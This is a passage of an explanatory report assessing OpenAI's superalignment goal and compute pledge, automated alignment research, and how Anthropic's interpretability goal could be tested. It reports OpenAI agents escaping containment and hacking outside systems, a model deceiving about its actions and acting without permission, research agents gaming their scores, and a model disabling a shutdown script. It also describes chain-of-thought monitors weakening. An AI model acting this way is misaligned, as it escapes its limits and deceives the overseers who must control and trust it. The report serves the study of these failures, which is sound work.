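Press coverage of the trial does not appear to include any testimony or exhibit on the 20% pledge. One reason may be that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers limited the trial's scope, telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). In May the advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The case was about OpenAI's obligations as a charity, so the verdict is not evidence of whether the company kept its promise on compute.

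In September 2024 Altman announced a new team, Mission Alignment, under Joshua Achiam. Its purpose was to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, which differed from Superalignment's research on controlling superintelligence. OpenAI closed the team in early 2026, moved its seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. By August Achiam had left the company too.

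That summer OpenAI reorganised again. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left, and Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over his role. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also reported the departures of Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had joined less than a year earlier. It cited a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in a messy reorganisation, just as those models were found to have escaped their closed test environments and hacked outside systems.

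*OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says that the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The team measures models' dangerous abilities to assess whether they could cause catastrophic harm. It does not do the research that the 2023 goal called for, so whether it still exists matters more for OpenAI's safety testing than for its alignment deadline.

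### What OpenAI has said since about the pledge and the goal

On 22 July 2024 five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), they also asked what steps OpenAI was taking to do so and, if it did not plan to keep the promise, what percentage safety research was getting instead. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) gives no figure from him for how much computing power safety work was then receiving. The next day Altman posted that OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted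 by NDTV.

Altman presented this as what OpenAI had said the previous July, but the wording had changed. He left out "secured to date", which made the pledge sound like a permanent fifth of all OpenAI's computing power. He also replaced superintelligence alignment with safety efforts in general. OpenAI was right that it had never reserved the computing power for a single team, and Leike had made the same point a year earlier. But the broader purpose was new, and it makes the promise much easier to keep, because safety efforts include work such as filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT. In 2023 OpenAI had explicitly listed that kind of work as separate.

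In August 2026, OpenAI said its new safety monitoring required about 20% extra computing, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This figure is easy to confuse with the pledge, but it covers watching models, not research on how to align superintelligence. OpenAI could perhaps count it towards the promise under Altman's 2024 wording, but should not under the original wording.

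OpenAI seems to have let the four-year goal lapse. No statement has turned up in which it withdraws the goal, repeats it or reports progress towards it. The 2023 announcement was still on the company's website in September 2026, with no note about the team's end or the state of the work. The letter to the senators and Altman's post were about the computing power, not the deadline. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safety approach dated 18 November 2026, has sections on containing models during research, monitoring them inside the company and preventing misuse after release, but none of its headings refers to the goal.

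### Whether safety lost out or the work moved

Leike said OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. The refused requests for chips and Campbell's description of how the company changed fit this explanation. So does the series of team closures, although reorganisations are common in a company growing this fast and each one had its own circumstances.

OpenAI said that alignment work belongs inside its research teams. Axios noted that Google and Meta had also spread their safety staff across teams, and that all the companies argued the work was better done throughout the company than in a separate group. This is reasonable, since people who train models are well placed to fix them, and it fits OpenAI's expectation in its 2023 announcement that many teams would contribute. Critics reply that a dedicated team is the best way to ensure safety work gets resources and a say in decisions.

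OpenAI had a dedicated team that still could not get the chips it asked for, which complicates the critics' case a little. A senior advocate may matter more than a separate team. The refusals are a bigger problem for OpenAI's explanation. They came before the company spread the team's work around, so integration cannot account for them. OpenAI may have planned to spend most of the 20% later, or a chip shortage may have affected everybody, but the company did not give Kahn either explanation. On the public evidence, Leike's account better explains the team's lack of computing power, and OpenAI's may explain part of what happened to the team's members.

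Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI researcher and a sceptic about near-term AGI, was less flattering about the team. He wrote that people who gather around an "impending Great Evil" drift towards extreme beliefs, become toxic to the organisation that funds them, and eventually leave. The Decoder considered the related possibility that OpenAI's managers had decided the danger was overestimated and cut resources to match. As evidence against this, it noted that Schulman, whom they had just put in charge of alignment, thought AGI might be near. OpenAI's later goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028 also counts against it, since the goal suggests that the company does not think powerful AI is far away.

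## OpenAI's plan against its milestones for 2025, 2026 and 2027

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team ten months into a four-year plan, but research on the problem continued. Some former members carried it on elsewhere, including Leike, who went to Anthropic. His timetable called for trusted techniques by mid-2025, an automated alignment researcher by mid-2026 and a solution for superintelligence by mid-2027. It is still a reasonable way to grade progress if work from any company counts.

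### What the team published before it closed

The team's best-known work, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, December 2023), studied what happens when a supervisor is much less capable than the system it supervises. People will be in that position with a superintelligence, but nobody can run that experiment yet, so the team had a small model supervise a large one instead.

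The researchers first trained the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then fine-tuned the large model, meaning that they trained it further, on these flawed labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on the correct answers to find the best it could do, which they called the ceiling. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

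(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the small supervisor model gets 60% of answers right and the ceiling is 90%. A student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap, while one that copies all its supervisor's mistakes scores 60% and has recovered none.

A student model can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned a great deal from pretraining, its first and largest round of training on text. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor only has to draw out this existing ability.

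The team tested models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining differed in computing power by a factor of up to ten million. The models answered 22 sets of language questions, solved chess puzzles, and predicted which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer. The last task is what a reward model does, so it is the closest to real alignment work.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain fine-tuning | Gap recovered with the best methods |
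|---|---|---|
| Language questions | About half, with GPT-4 as student and a supervisor at GPT-2's level | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% where the two models were close in size | Higher, especially for the larger students |
| ChatGPT preferences | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | 10 to 20 points more |

The gain on language questions came from a small change to the training objective, which rewarded the student for making confident predictions even when they contradicted the labels. In a few cases the student fit the true answers better than the flawed labels it had trained on.

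For chess puzzles, the team used a chain of models in which the smallest supervised a slightly larger one, which supervised the next, and so on. This is a small-scale version of OpenAI's plan to have each generation of AI help align the next. The method worked well on chess, but in early experiments it helped only a little on language questions and not at all on predicting which ChatGPT responses people prefer.

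Burns and his colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in practice. They concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They also gave two reasons why their results might be too optimistic. A superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so it could easily learn to copy its supervisors' mistakes, but the large models in their experiments had no such practice at imitating small ones. The large models had also seen human-level answers to similar questions in pretraining, while a future model will have no text containing superhuman answers to learn from.

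The experiment also didn't test for deception. The student had no reason to hide what it could do, so a high score would show that a weak supervisor can draw out an ability, but not that it can catch a model that is pretending to be aligned, and OpenAI's plan required both.

### Mid-2025: a trusted set of techniques

Leike had wanted mostly engineering to be left by this date, but no company had got that far.

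*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on how well the student can do and traces them mainly to the quality of the supervisor and to the training objective. It also warns that a student trained too hard on weak labels learns the supervisor's errors. The OpenAI team had seen this happen when the gap between the models was large, with the student's accuracy often rising and then falling before it had gone through the training data once. With a superintelligence the weak supervisor is a person, and nobody can replace people with better ones. Scalable oversight was supposed to solve this by giving the person AI help, so weak-to-strong training was not enough by itself.

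The published methods were also still weak in practice. Two Anthropic researchers later spent seven days tuning four of them on a chat-preference task, and the best recovered 23% of the gap.

OpenAI had meanwhile come to rely on a method for checking models that was not part of its 2023 plan. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. If developers reward only the final result, training gives the model no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of these steps, so a person or another model can look for them there. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls chain-of-thought monitoring the company's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training has worked. This was progress towards the 2025 milestone because it gave researchers evidence about a model's plans as well as its actions.

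The field missed the mid-2025 milestone of an agreed solution and, on Pachocki's account, had still not reached it in September 2026. In April 2025 Amodei asked the industry to put more effort into interpretability, because he thought developers needed a reliable way to look inside models and did not have one. Pachocki's essay, published more than three years after OpenAI announced its goal, also describes the remaining work as research rather than engineering. He wrote that "we do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization" and that one seems unlikely soon without the help of more powerful AI. Without such a theory, developers cannot predict how a model will apply its training to new situations.

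### Mid-2026: an automated alignment researcher

The best evidence that AI can do alignment research comes from Anthropic, which had agents working on it by early 2026. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a code editor, to carry out a task in many steps. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduced three kinds of fault in language models with little human help, including sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

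In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced a more ambitious experiment. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had given the weak-to-strong problem itself to nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. Leike was a co-author, as was Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had also worked on the OpenAI paper. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. In five days they recovered 97% of the gap on the chat-preference task, where the two human researchers had recovered 23%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

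The comparison somewhat favors the agents. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Both models in the experiment were also tiny by commercial standards, at half a billion and four billion parameters. When the researchers tried two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and coding tasks, one worked on both and the other failed on coding. They then tried a leading idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the improvement of half a point was too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspected a fault in how they had measured the model's preferences, but so far the 97% result has been shown only on small models.

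The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. They exploited accidental patterns in the data, kept the luckiest of many random runs, and used the scoring system to work out some of the correct answers. The researchers tried to close these loopholes, but the agents found others. Wen and colleagues concluded that researchers should test the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

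The largest study so far, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), tested whether agents could repair ten known faults in models with two to seven billion parameters. The faults included deception, sycophancy, invented facts, social bias and compliance with jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip.

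For each fault, the agents had to improve scores on three to five public benchmarks. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean, so an agent got no credit if it left even one benchmark unimproved. They also kept one benchmark per fault hidden from the agents and ran a separate audit, in which another model invented new scenarios to provoke the fault. The leading methods improved the hidden benchmark for all ten faults, usually did well in the audit, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

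Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. They spent up to eight hours on their proposals and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and the people closed 20%.

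The researchers did not present this as a fair contest. The people could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. Three of the seven comparisons were especially weak because no human idea for those faults scored above zero after the researchers rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following precise instructions. For five of the faults the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points, but those methods still passed the check for damage because the test was too small to rule out chance. The agents' methods may therefore have a drawback that the headline results leave out.

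A second experiment in the study was closer to what OpenAI had planned. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and raised the model's score in the alignment audit to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training, so 65% is impressive for only about 2,400 training examples. But Anthropic had already given the early version some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 could choose only the data, not the method. The two models were also almost equally capable, so the experiment provides little evidence about a supervisor much less capable than the model it supervises.

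OpenAI plans to run automated researchers on a very large scale, and both of Anthropic's larger studies used teams of agents. A study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. If that holds for research, checking one automated researcher would not show that a large group of them was safe.

OpenAI's automated research intern covers more kinds of work, but outsiders can check less of the evidence for it. In its September 2026 post, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures measure effort. To measure success, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge the results of tasks, but could include only those whose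 outcome could be established. Success rates generally rose between January and July, although people still had to step in during many of the longer tasks.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' work by type and found that they wrote far more code than in January and did more technical support and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share of their output, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. The company warned that research as a whole was probably not speeding up as fast as these measures were rising, because the tasks hardest to automate become the new bottlenecks.

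OpenAI now aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. Leike wanted that kind of system nearly ready by mid-2026, more than a year and a half earlier, and the whole project was due to end about eight months before the new target. OpenAI described its progress towards that date as strong.

By mid-2026, AI could do a substantial part of alignment research under human direction, much more than Leike's team got from GPT-4 in 2023. It could not do 99% of the work or take over the research agenda, so OpenAI missed the milestone as Leike described it, though it partly met it if a useful research assistant is enough.

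### July 2027: aligning superintelligence

OpenAI's 2026 statements about its newest models are the most useful evidence on the final milestone. Pachocki reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was "significantly better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But he also wrote that OpenAI was steadily losing its ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring.

Pachocki gave three reasons why monitoring a model's chain of thought, OpenAI's main check, is currently getting weaker as its models improve. First, a model's reasoning increasingly mixes with its messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to avoid training the reasoning too. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, they can do more without writing their reasoning down. He thought researchers might overcome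 these problems, perhaps by combining the chain of thought with monitors that read a model's internal activations.

Pachocki also described weaknesses in the two main ways of training a model to be aligned. In one, an AI grader scores the model's behaviour against written principles. This works well in the average case, but the model may fail in situations the training did not cover. In the other, developers start from examples of good behaviour and rely on the model to generalise from them. Later training on very hard goals can undo this, because the model may learn to bend its principles to reach the goal.

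#### The incidents and pauses

The first weakness showed up in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a restricted environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to Pachocki, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions outside the scope of their task and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, which it later restored with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it added further limits on Astra because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, in the training work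 OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Pausing one model may therefore give safety researchers little extra time, because the chips move to other work.

OpenAI paused again in September, halting training of its most capable models after an agent in training found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. Later that month it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision it said was unrelated to the pause. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the cancellation in a Wall Street Journal interview, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes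 used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

The cancellation is evidence that OpenAI's tests can detect a worse model and that the company will sometimes give up a release because of the results. It is also evidence that alignment can get worse from one version to the next, only weeks after Pachocki reported a large improvement. A company that had solved the core technical challenges would not expect such a setback at this level of capability, let alone with a superintelligence.

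#### What OpenAI now asks of itself

The day the cancellation became public, OpenAI also set out, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, what evidence a developer should have before it continues a large training run. The document borrows the idea of safety cases from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft would be difficult, because new abilities bring new complexity.

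Under the guidelines, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and track whether a model can detect when it is being tested. Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, and a monitor should be able to pause a run automatically before it causes harm. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover the use of a finished model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI would probably need a good safety case to prove it had succeeded, since in 2023 it promised evidence that would convince other experts. Three years later it was still working out what such a case should contain.

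By 18 November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases into its process. It also wrote that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research, so it trains its most advanced models without live internet access and depends heavily on containment. Containment is sensible, but it substitutes for the alignment that the company hoped to achieve by the following July.

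At the end of November, Altman and Brockman said that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They proposed capability limits, and the test for the first would focus on whether people can monitor the model. In 2023 OpenAI had wanted to align a system vastly smarter than people, but its leaders now think that would not be enough and that people should decide how much smarter such systems may become.

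OpenAI has not officially given up on July 2027, but it will almost certainly miss that date, because its automated researcher is due in 2028 and its main check on its models is weakening. A sudden acceleration, which Leike's plan allowed for, could still make the date reachable. Pachocki expects AI to play a growing part in its own development, but he hopes companies will slow down, because he believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

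### What AI can and cannot yet do in alignment research

Agents are now good at running experiments that produce a score. They can propose a method, write the code, train a model, read the result and try again. They also cost less than people. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for each agent and $150 an hour for each human researcher.

Agents can also choose ideas when the problem is well defined. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that started from a human researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. In the earlier weak-to-strong study, giving each agent a different broad direction helped, because agents without one soon converged on a few approaches. The studies differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell how much human direction still adds, but it adds less than many researchers would probably have guessed.

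People still choose the problems. In Chen's study, people picked the ten faults, selected and checked the benchmarks, hid some of the tests and decided what counted as cheating. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from coming up with ideas and testing them to designing good measurements, which is a large part of the work Leike hoped to hand over.

Judging whether an answer is right is even harder to automate. Leike told Filan in 2023 that the task he most cared about had no reliable answer key, since even alignment researchers disagree about what good alignment research is, so he favoured tests with planted flaws. The 2026 successes all depended on a score that the researchers trusted. Chen and colleagues said a main limit of their approach was faults that nobody has yet noticed, or that were too minor in weaker models to justify a benchmark.

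A score does not guarantee honest work either. A monitor caught 39 cheating attempts among the 1,601 methods in Chen's study, most of which involved re-running the same method to get a better result by chance. None of these made it into the reported results, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. On a problem with no score, a person would have to find errors by reading the work, and the automated researcher might be better at producing convincing mistakes than the person is at finding them.

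A general solution to the weak-to-strong problem would be one way to extend the agents beyond problems with a score, because people could then train a strong model to do work they can't fully judge. This is why the 97% result attracted attention and why the failed trial on a production model matters.

Leike argued in 2023 that automation would favour safety, because far more people work on making AI more capable than on aligning it, and the smaller group would gain more if both could automate the same tasks. Chen and colleagues worry that automation could instead favour capability research, which usually gets quick and clear feedback. The most serious alignment faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. Alignment research could therefore keep improving and still fall further behind capability research.

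## What Anthropic's 2027 goal says and what test would show it met

Anthropic explained its interpretability goal in far less detail than OpenAI explained its alignment goal. Dario Amodei gave it one sentence in his essay of 24 April 2025, describing the stage the research should reach as "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He didn't say what test would show that Anthropic had reached it or who would judge, so outsiders have to decide both for themselves.

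### The wording

Strictly, "by 2027" means before 1 January 2027, which gave Anthropic 20 months. Many people use the phrase to mean any time that year, which would give it 32. Amodei's worry about a race with AI capabilities supports the earlier date. But the phrase is ambiguous, so it is fairer to wait until the end of 2027 before judging the goal missed.

Testing whether "most" problems are detected requires a list of problems to count against. Amodei's essay gives one, but as part of a long-run hope for a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of issues in a state-of-the-art model, including tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, weaknesses to jailbreaks, and the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. This is close to the "MRI for AI" in his separate bet on the next 5 to 10 years, so the 2027 goal is presumably less ambitious.

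Even with an agreed list, "most" could mean most kinds of problem or most individual cases. If the list had ten kinds, Anthropic's tools could detect six of them, all fairly harmless habits such as flattering users, and still miss deception, the problem for which Amodei most wanted to look inside the model. A fair test would therefore report deception separately, so that success on easier problems could not make up for failure on that one.

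"Reliably" implies a detection rate (the share of real faults that the testers find) and a false-alarm rate, but Amodei gave neither. It also matters whether the testers know what to look for, because confirming a suspected fault is easier than finding one without hints. Searching without hints is closer to what a developer faces before a release.

The word "interpretability" is the hardest to define. The goal could mean that researchers find most problems by examining a model's internals alone, or that this work finds most of the problems that behavioural tests miss. Suppose a set of models contains 100 problems. Behavioural tests find 80 of them, and interpretability finds 60, of which 50 are among the 80. Anthropic would have met the goal on the first reading, because interpretability found most of the problems. It would have narrowly missed the goal on the second, because interpretability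 found only 10 of the 20 that behavioural tests missed.

Anthropic says its interpretability team aims to identify problems that are "hard to see from the outside", which supports the second reading. Amodei's comparison of interpretability to a test set, the examples developers keep out of training so they can check a model fairly, also supports it. But the first reading is closer to what he wrote. A third, much looser reading is that interpretability played some part in finding most problems. That would make the goal nearly impossible to miss, since a developer can run an interpretability tool alongside any other test.

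A press report by Gülen (2025), *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, described the goal as reliably detecting most AI model problems. This weakens the goal by leaving out interpretability, so any detection method would count. The headline overstates it, suggesting a full understanding of AI, which Amodei had expected to come years later.

### How many faults the testers have to find

Engineers who inspect metal for cracks have long-established statistics for a similar problem. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) describes NASA's rules. For critical metal parts of crewed spacecraft, inspectors must show with 95% confidence that their method has at least a 90% chance of detecting a flaw of a given size. One accepted way to show this is to make at least 29 specimens with flaws of that size and have the inspectors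 find every one.

The number 29 comes from a short calculation. If a method finds a share p of all faults, the chance that it finds n in a row is pⁿ. A method that finds half of all faults has a 0.5⁵ = 3.1% chance of finding five in a row. If testers plant five faults and find all five, they can therefore claim a detection rate above 50% with 95% confidence, because a method with a rate of 50% or lower would find all five less than 5% of the time. Four out of four is not enough, since 0.5⁴ is 6.3%. Claiming a rate above 90% takes 29 out of 29, since 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%.

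| Detection rate claimed, with 95% confidence | Planted faults that testers must find without a miss |
|---|---|
| Above 50% | 5 |
| Above 80% | 14 |
| Above 90% | 29 |
| Above 99% | 299 |
| Above 99.9% | 2,995 |

If the testers miss one fault, they need 8 attempts instead of 5 to claim that they find more than 50% of faults, and 46 instead of 29 to claim more than 90%.

Five faults would be enough to show the goal met on its weakest reading, in which "reliably detect most" means only a detection rate above one half. But few people would call a test reliable if it might miss 4 faults in 10. A more natural reading is that the tools detect most of the listed kinds of problem, and detect each of those kinds at a high rate. With ten kinds and a 90% standard for each, testers would need 290 faulty models, or 29 of each kind. Pooling the kinds would require far fewer models, but 29 successes spread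 across ten kinds support a claim only about the mixture. The tools could miss nearly every case of a kind that makes up a tenth of the mixture without the testers noticing.

The faults also have to be comparable and independent. NASA's method applies to one flaw size at a time, and a result for large cracks proves nothing about small ones. A model that lies in every conversation is like a large crack, while one that lies once in ten thousand conversations, and only when the stakes are high, is like a small one. To find the smallest crack they can detect reliably, engineers use 40 to 60 flaws of varying sizes and estimate how detection changes with size. According to AFGROW, a reference site on crack growth in aircraft, the US Air Force and many others prefer this approach because it is more useful. It would be more useful for AI too, because it would show how subtle a fault has to be before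 the tools miss it. The faults must be independent, so testers cannot count 29 copies of one model, trained by one recipe with small changes, as 29 separate trials.

Testers must also apply the tools to sound models to measure the false-alarm rate. By the same calculation, if they get no false alarms on 59 sound models, they can claim a rate below 5% with 95% confidence. To claim a rate below 1%, they need 299 sound models with no false alarms. NASA sets no maximum rate, but Koshti and colleagues suggest 1% with 95% confidence. They also warn that inspectors who reduce false alarms may become able to find only larger flaws.

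Someone other than the tools' builders should plant the faults, and should use new ones each time. Amodei similarly argued that if developers repeatedly use interpretability to diagnose a model and change its training until the result looks good, the check gradually loses its independence, even if nobody trains on it directly. A fixed set of 29 planted faults would lose its independence in the same way if a team used it to improve its tools.

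### How many alarms would be real

A test that passes these checks can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models have a serious fault, and the test detects 90% of the faulty models and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It would flag 18 faulty models and 49 sound ones.

| | Faulty models | Sound models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Passed | 2 | 931 | 933 |
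| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, about 27%, are real. In general, if b is the share of models with a fault, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

db / (db + f(1 − b))

If one model in five had a fault, the same test would give 180 true alarms and 40 false ones, so about 82% of the alarms would be real. Statistical Engineering's *False Positives* explains that the detection and false-alarm rates depend only on the test, while the share of alarms that are real also depends on what people test. In its example, 30 parts in a batch of 10,000 are defective. Tossing a coin for each part would flag about half of the defective ones, but only about 0.3% of the flagged parts would be defective.

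A company could truthfully tell outsiders that its tools find 90% of faults even if most of its alarms were false, and its engineers might then start to ignore the alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share of real alarms in the example from 27% to about 65%, far more than any improvement in detection could. A pass is still quite informative, because only 2 of the 933 models that passed have a fault, or about 0.2%, compared with 2% of all the models tested.

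Companies release only a few frontier models each year, so the example fits better if each of the 1,000 items is a separate behaviour or conversation that an automated monitor checks. Real faults may be far rarer than 2% in that setting. For whole models, nobody knows b, so nobody can say how seriously to take a single alarm without investigating it.

### Why planted faults may mislead

Planted faults are convenient because testers know which faults are there. Aerospace engineers use them too, but Koshti and colleagues distinguish flaws placed in a part on purpose from flaws that arise in manufacture or use. Engineers can relate the two with a transfer function, which converts the signal an instrument gives for one type of flaw into the signal it would give for the other. They can build one because they have real cracked parts to compare. Interpretability researchers, however, have very few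 natural examples of the most worrying faults. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that there was no evidence of dangerous behaviour emerging in a more naturalistic way, or of a general intent to deceive in order to gain power.

A planted fault can be too easy to find. According to *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours, models that freely confess are trivial to detect and poor stand-ins for concealed misalignment. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour can also leave traces of it in the model's activations, even on unrelated text. A tool that picks up these traces may do well in the test but fail on a model whose fault arose gradually during ordinary training.

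It can also be too hard to find for reasons unrelated to concealment. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, for example when deciding whether to buy a car. The original training had damaged the models, lowering their scores for ordinary conversation to 86% of the unmodified model's and making their written reasoning easy to tell apart from its reasoning. Because the researchers had trained them to answer only "yes" or "no", some gave no explanation when asked for one.

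Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules again with a gentler method, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and this restored much of the lost ability. They ran nine interpretability tools on both versions. One of them, the logit lens, treats a model's intermediate activations as if they were its final ones and reads off the words they would produce. It improved most on the models that had recovered the most general ability. In a second collection of 19 models, the logit lens also tended to work better the closer a model stayed to the original. These are correlations on models far smaller than commercial ones, and other tools may behave differently. Still, they mean that two teams could plant the same fault, test the same tool and reach different conclusions because they trained the model differently.

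The bias can also favour behavioural tests. One reader of Neel Nanda's 2025 essay on interpretability, discussed below, pointed out that companies train their commercial models hard to seem friendly and honest, while researchers who plant faults in models usually don't train them this way. Asking a model about its hidden goals may therefore work better in an experiment than on a commercial model, in which case experiments with planted faults would understate how much interpretability adds.

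Testers could instead use faults that arose naturally, but they would have to establish that each one is real. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a Gemini model that sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, even after a request to allow the shutdown. The model seemed to be resisting human control, but the researchers read its chain of thought and found that it was confused by two instructions it could not satisfy together. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. A tool that flagged this model for resisting control would have raised a false alarm, and testers who had labelled the model as misaligned without investigating would have counted that as a success.

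Faults that nobody has thought of are a harder problem, because testers cannot plant or list them. The total number of faults is therefore unknown, and so is the share that testers detect. In similar cases, statisticians can partly solve this by comparing two independent searches. If one team finds 20 faults in a model and a second team finds 15, including 10 of the same ones, the second team has found half of the first team's faults. If it found half of all faults, the model has about 30, of which 5 remain undiscovered. But this estimate works only if all faults are about equally easy to find, and it omits any that neither team's methods can detect.

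Anthropic could also record what its interpretability tools flag before each release and compare those findings with the problems discovered over the following year. This would test the tools on naturally occurring faults that weren't known in advance, although it would miss any that stayed hidden. The comparison would take a year for each model, so a test of the 2027 goal would have to start by the end of 2026.

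### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted in May 2025 that the approach could become highly reliable. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), he argued against a view he once held, that developers must look inside a model to know whether it is aligned because internal processes are harder to fake than behaviour.

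Nanda agreed that behaviour can mislead but thought that people who made this argument judged behavioural tests more strictly than interpretability. Tools such as sparse autoencoders rebuild a model's activations imperfectly, and researchers cannot be sure that the missing part is unimportant. Progress is hard to measure because researchers have no known correct account of what is happening inside a model to check their findings against. A capable system might also learn to arrange its computations in ways that the tools cannot read.

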